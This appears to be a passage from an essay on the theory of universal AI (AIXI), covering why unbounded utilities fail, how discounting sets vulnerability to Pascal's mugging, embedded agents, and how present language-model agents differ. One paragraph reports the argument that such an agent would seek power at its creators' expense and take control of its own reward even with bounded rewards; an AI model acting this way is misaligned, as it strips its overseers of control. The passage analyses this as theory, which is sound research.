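Some researchers still treat AIXI as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and as theoretically well understood. That ideal includes a bound on reward. The theorems rule out an agent that chooses by expected utility with a complexity prior and a computable unbounded utility function, so giving AIXI more computing power or a better goal cannot produce one. A designer has to change the prior, the utility function or the decision rule.

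The size of the bound a designer chooses affects what the agent does, as with the constant s in the previous section. For an agent with rewards between 0 and 1, the discount sets this size. With the earlier discount of 1% per step, the total discounted reward is at most 100. The agent will give up a certain reward of 1 now for a promise of the largest reward at every step if it gives the promise a probability above 1%. With a discount of one in a million, the threshold falls to one in a million (derived here). Lowering the discount to make the agent more patient therefore also makes it more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

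Bounding an agent's rewards doesn't make it safe either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* repeats the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Even with bounded rewards, an agent that expects 99% of the maximum can gain by taking more control over its reward if this raises the expectation to 99.9%.

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents that are part of the universe they predict and must also predict their own actions. Their agents start with a prior over all computable universes, so unbounded rewards would cause the same problem. For each action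 and each k, the prior would include a universe that reproduces the agent's past, has the agent take that action, and then gives it a reward of 2^k (derived here).

Current AI systems don't work this way. Meulemans and colleagues describe language-model agents as pretrained predictors that developers train further with model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system's behaviour according to which past actions earned reward. The predictor serves mainly as a starting point for the policy. The system never has to add up utilities over all computable hypotheses, and its training uses finitely many episodes with finite rewards, so the average reward is always finite.

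A trained system might still reason explicitly about tiny probabilities and vast stakes when someone presents it with Pascal's mugging. Whether it would pay depends on what it learned in training, so finding out requires testing it.
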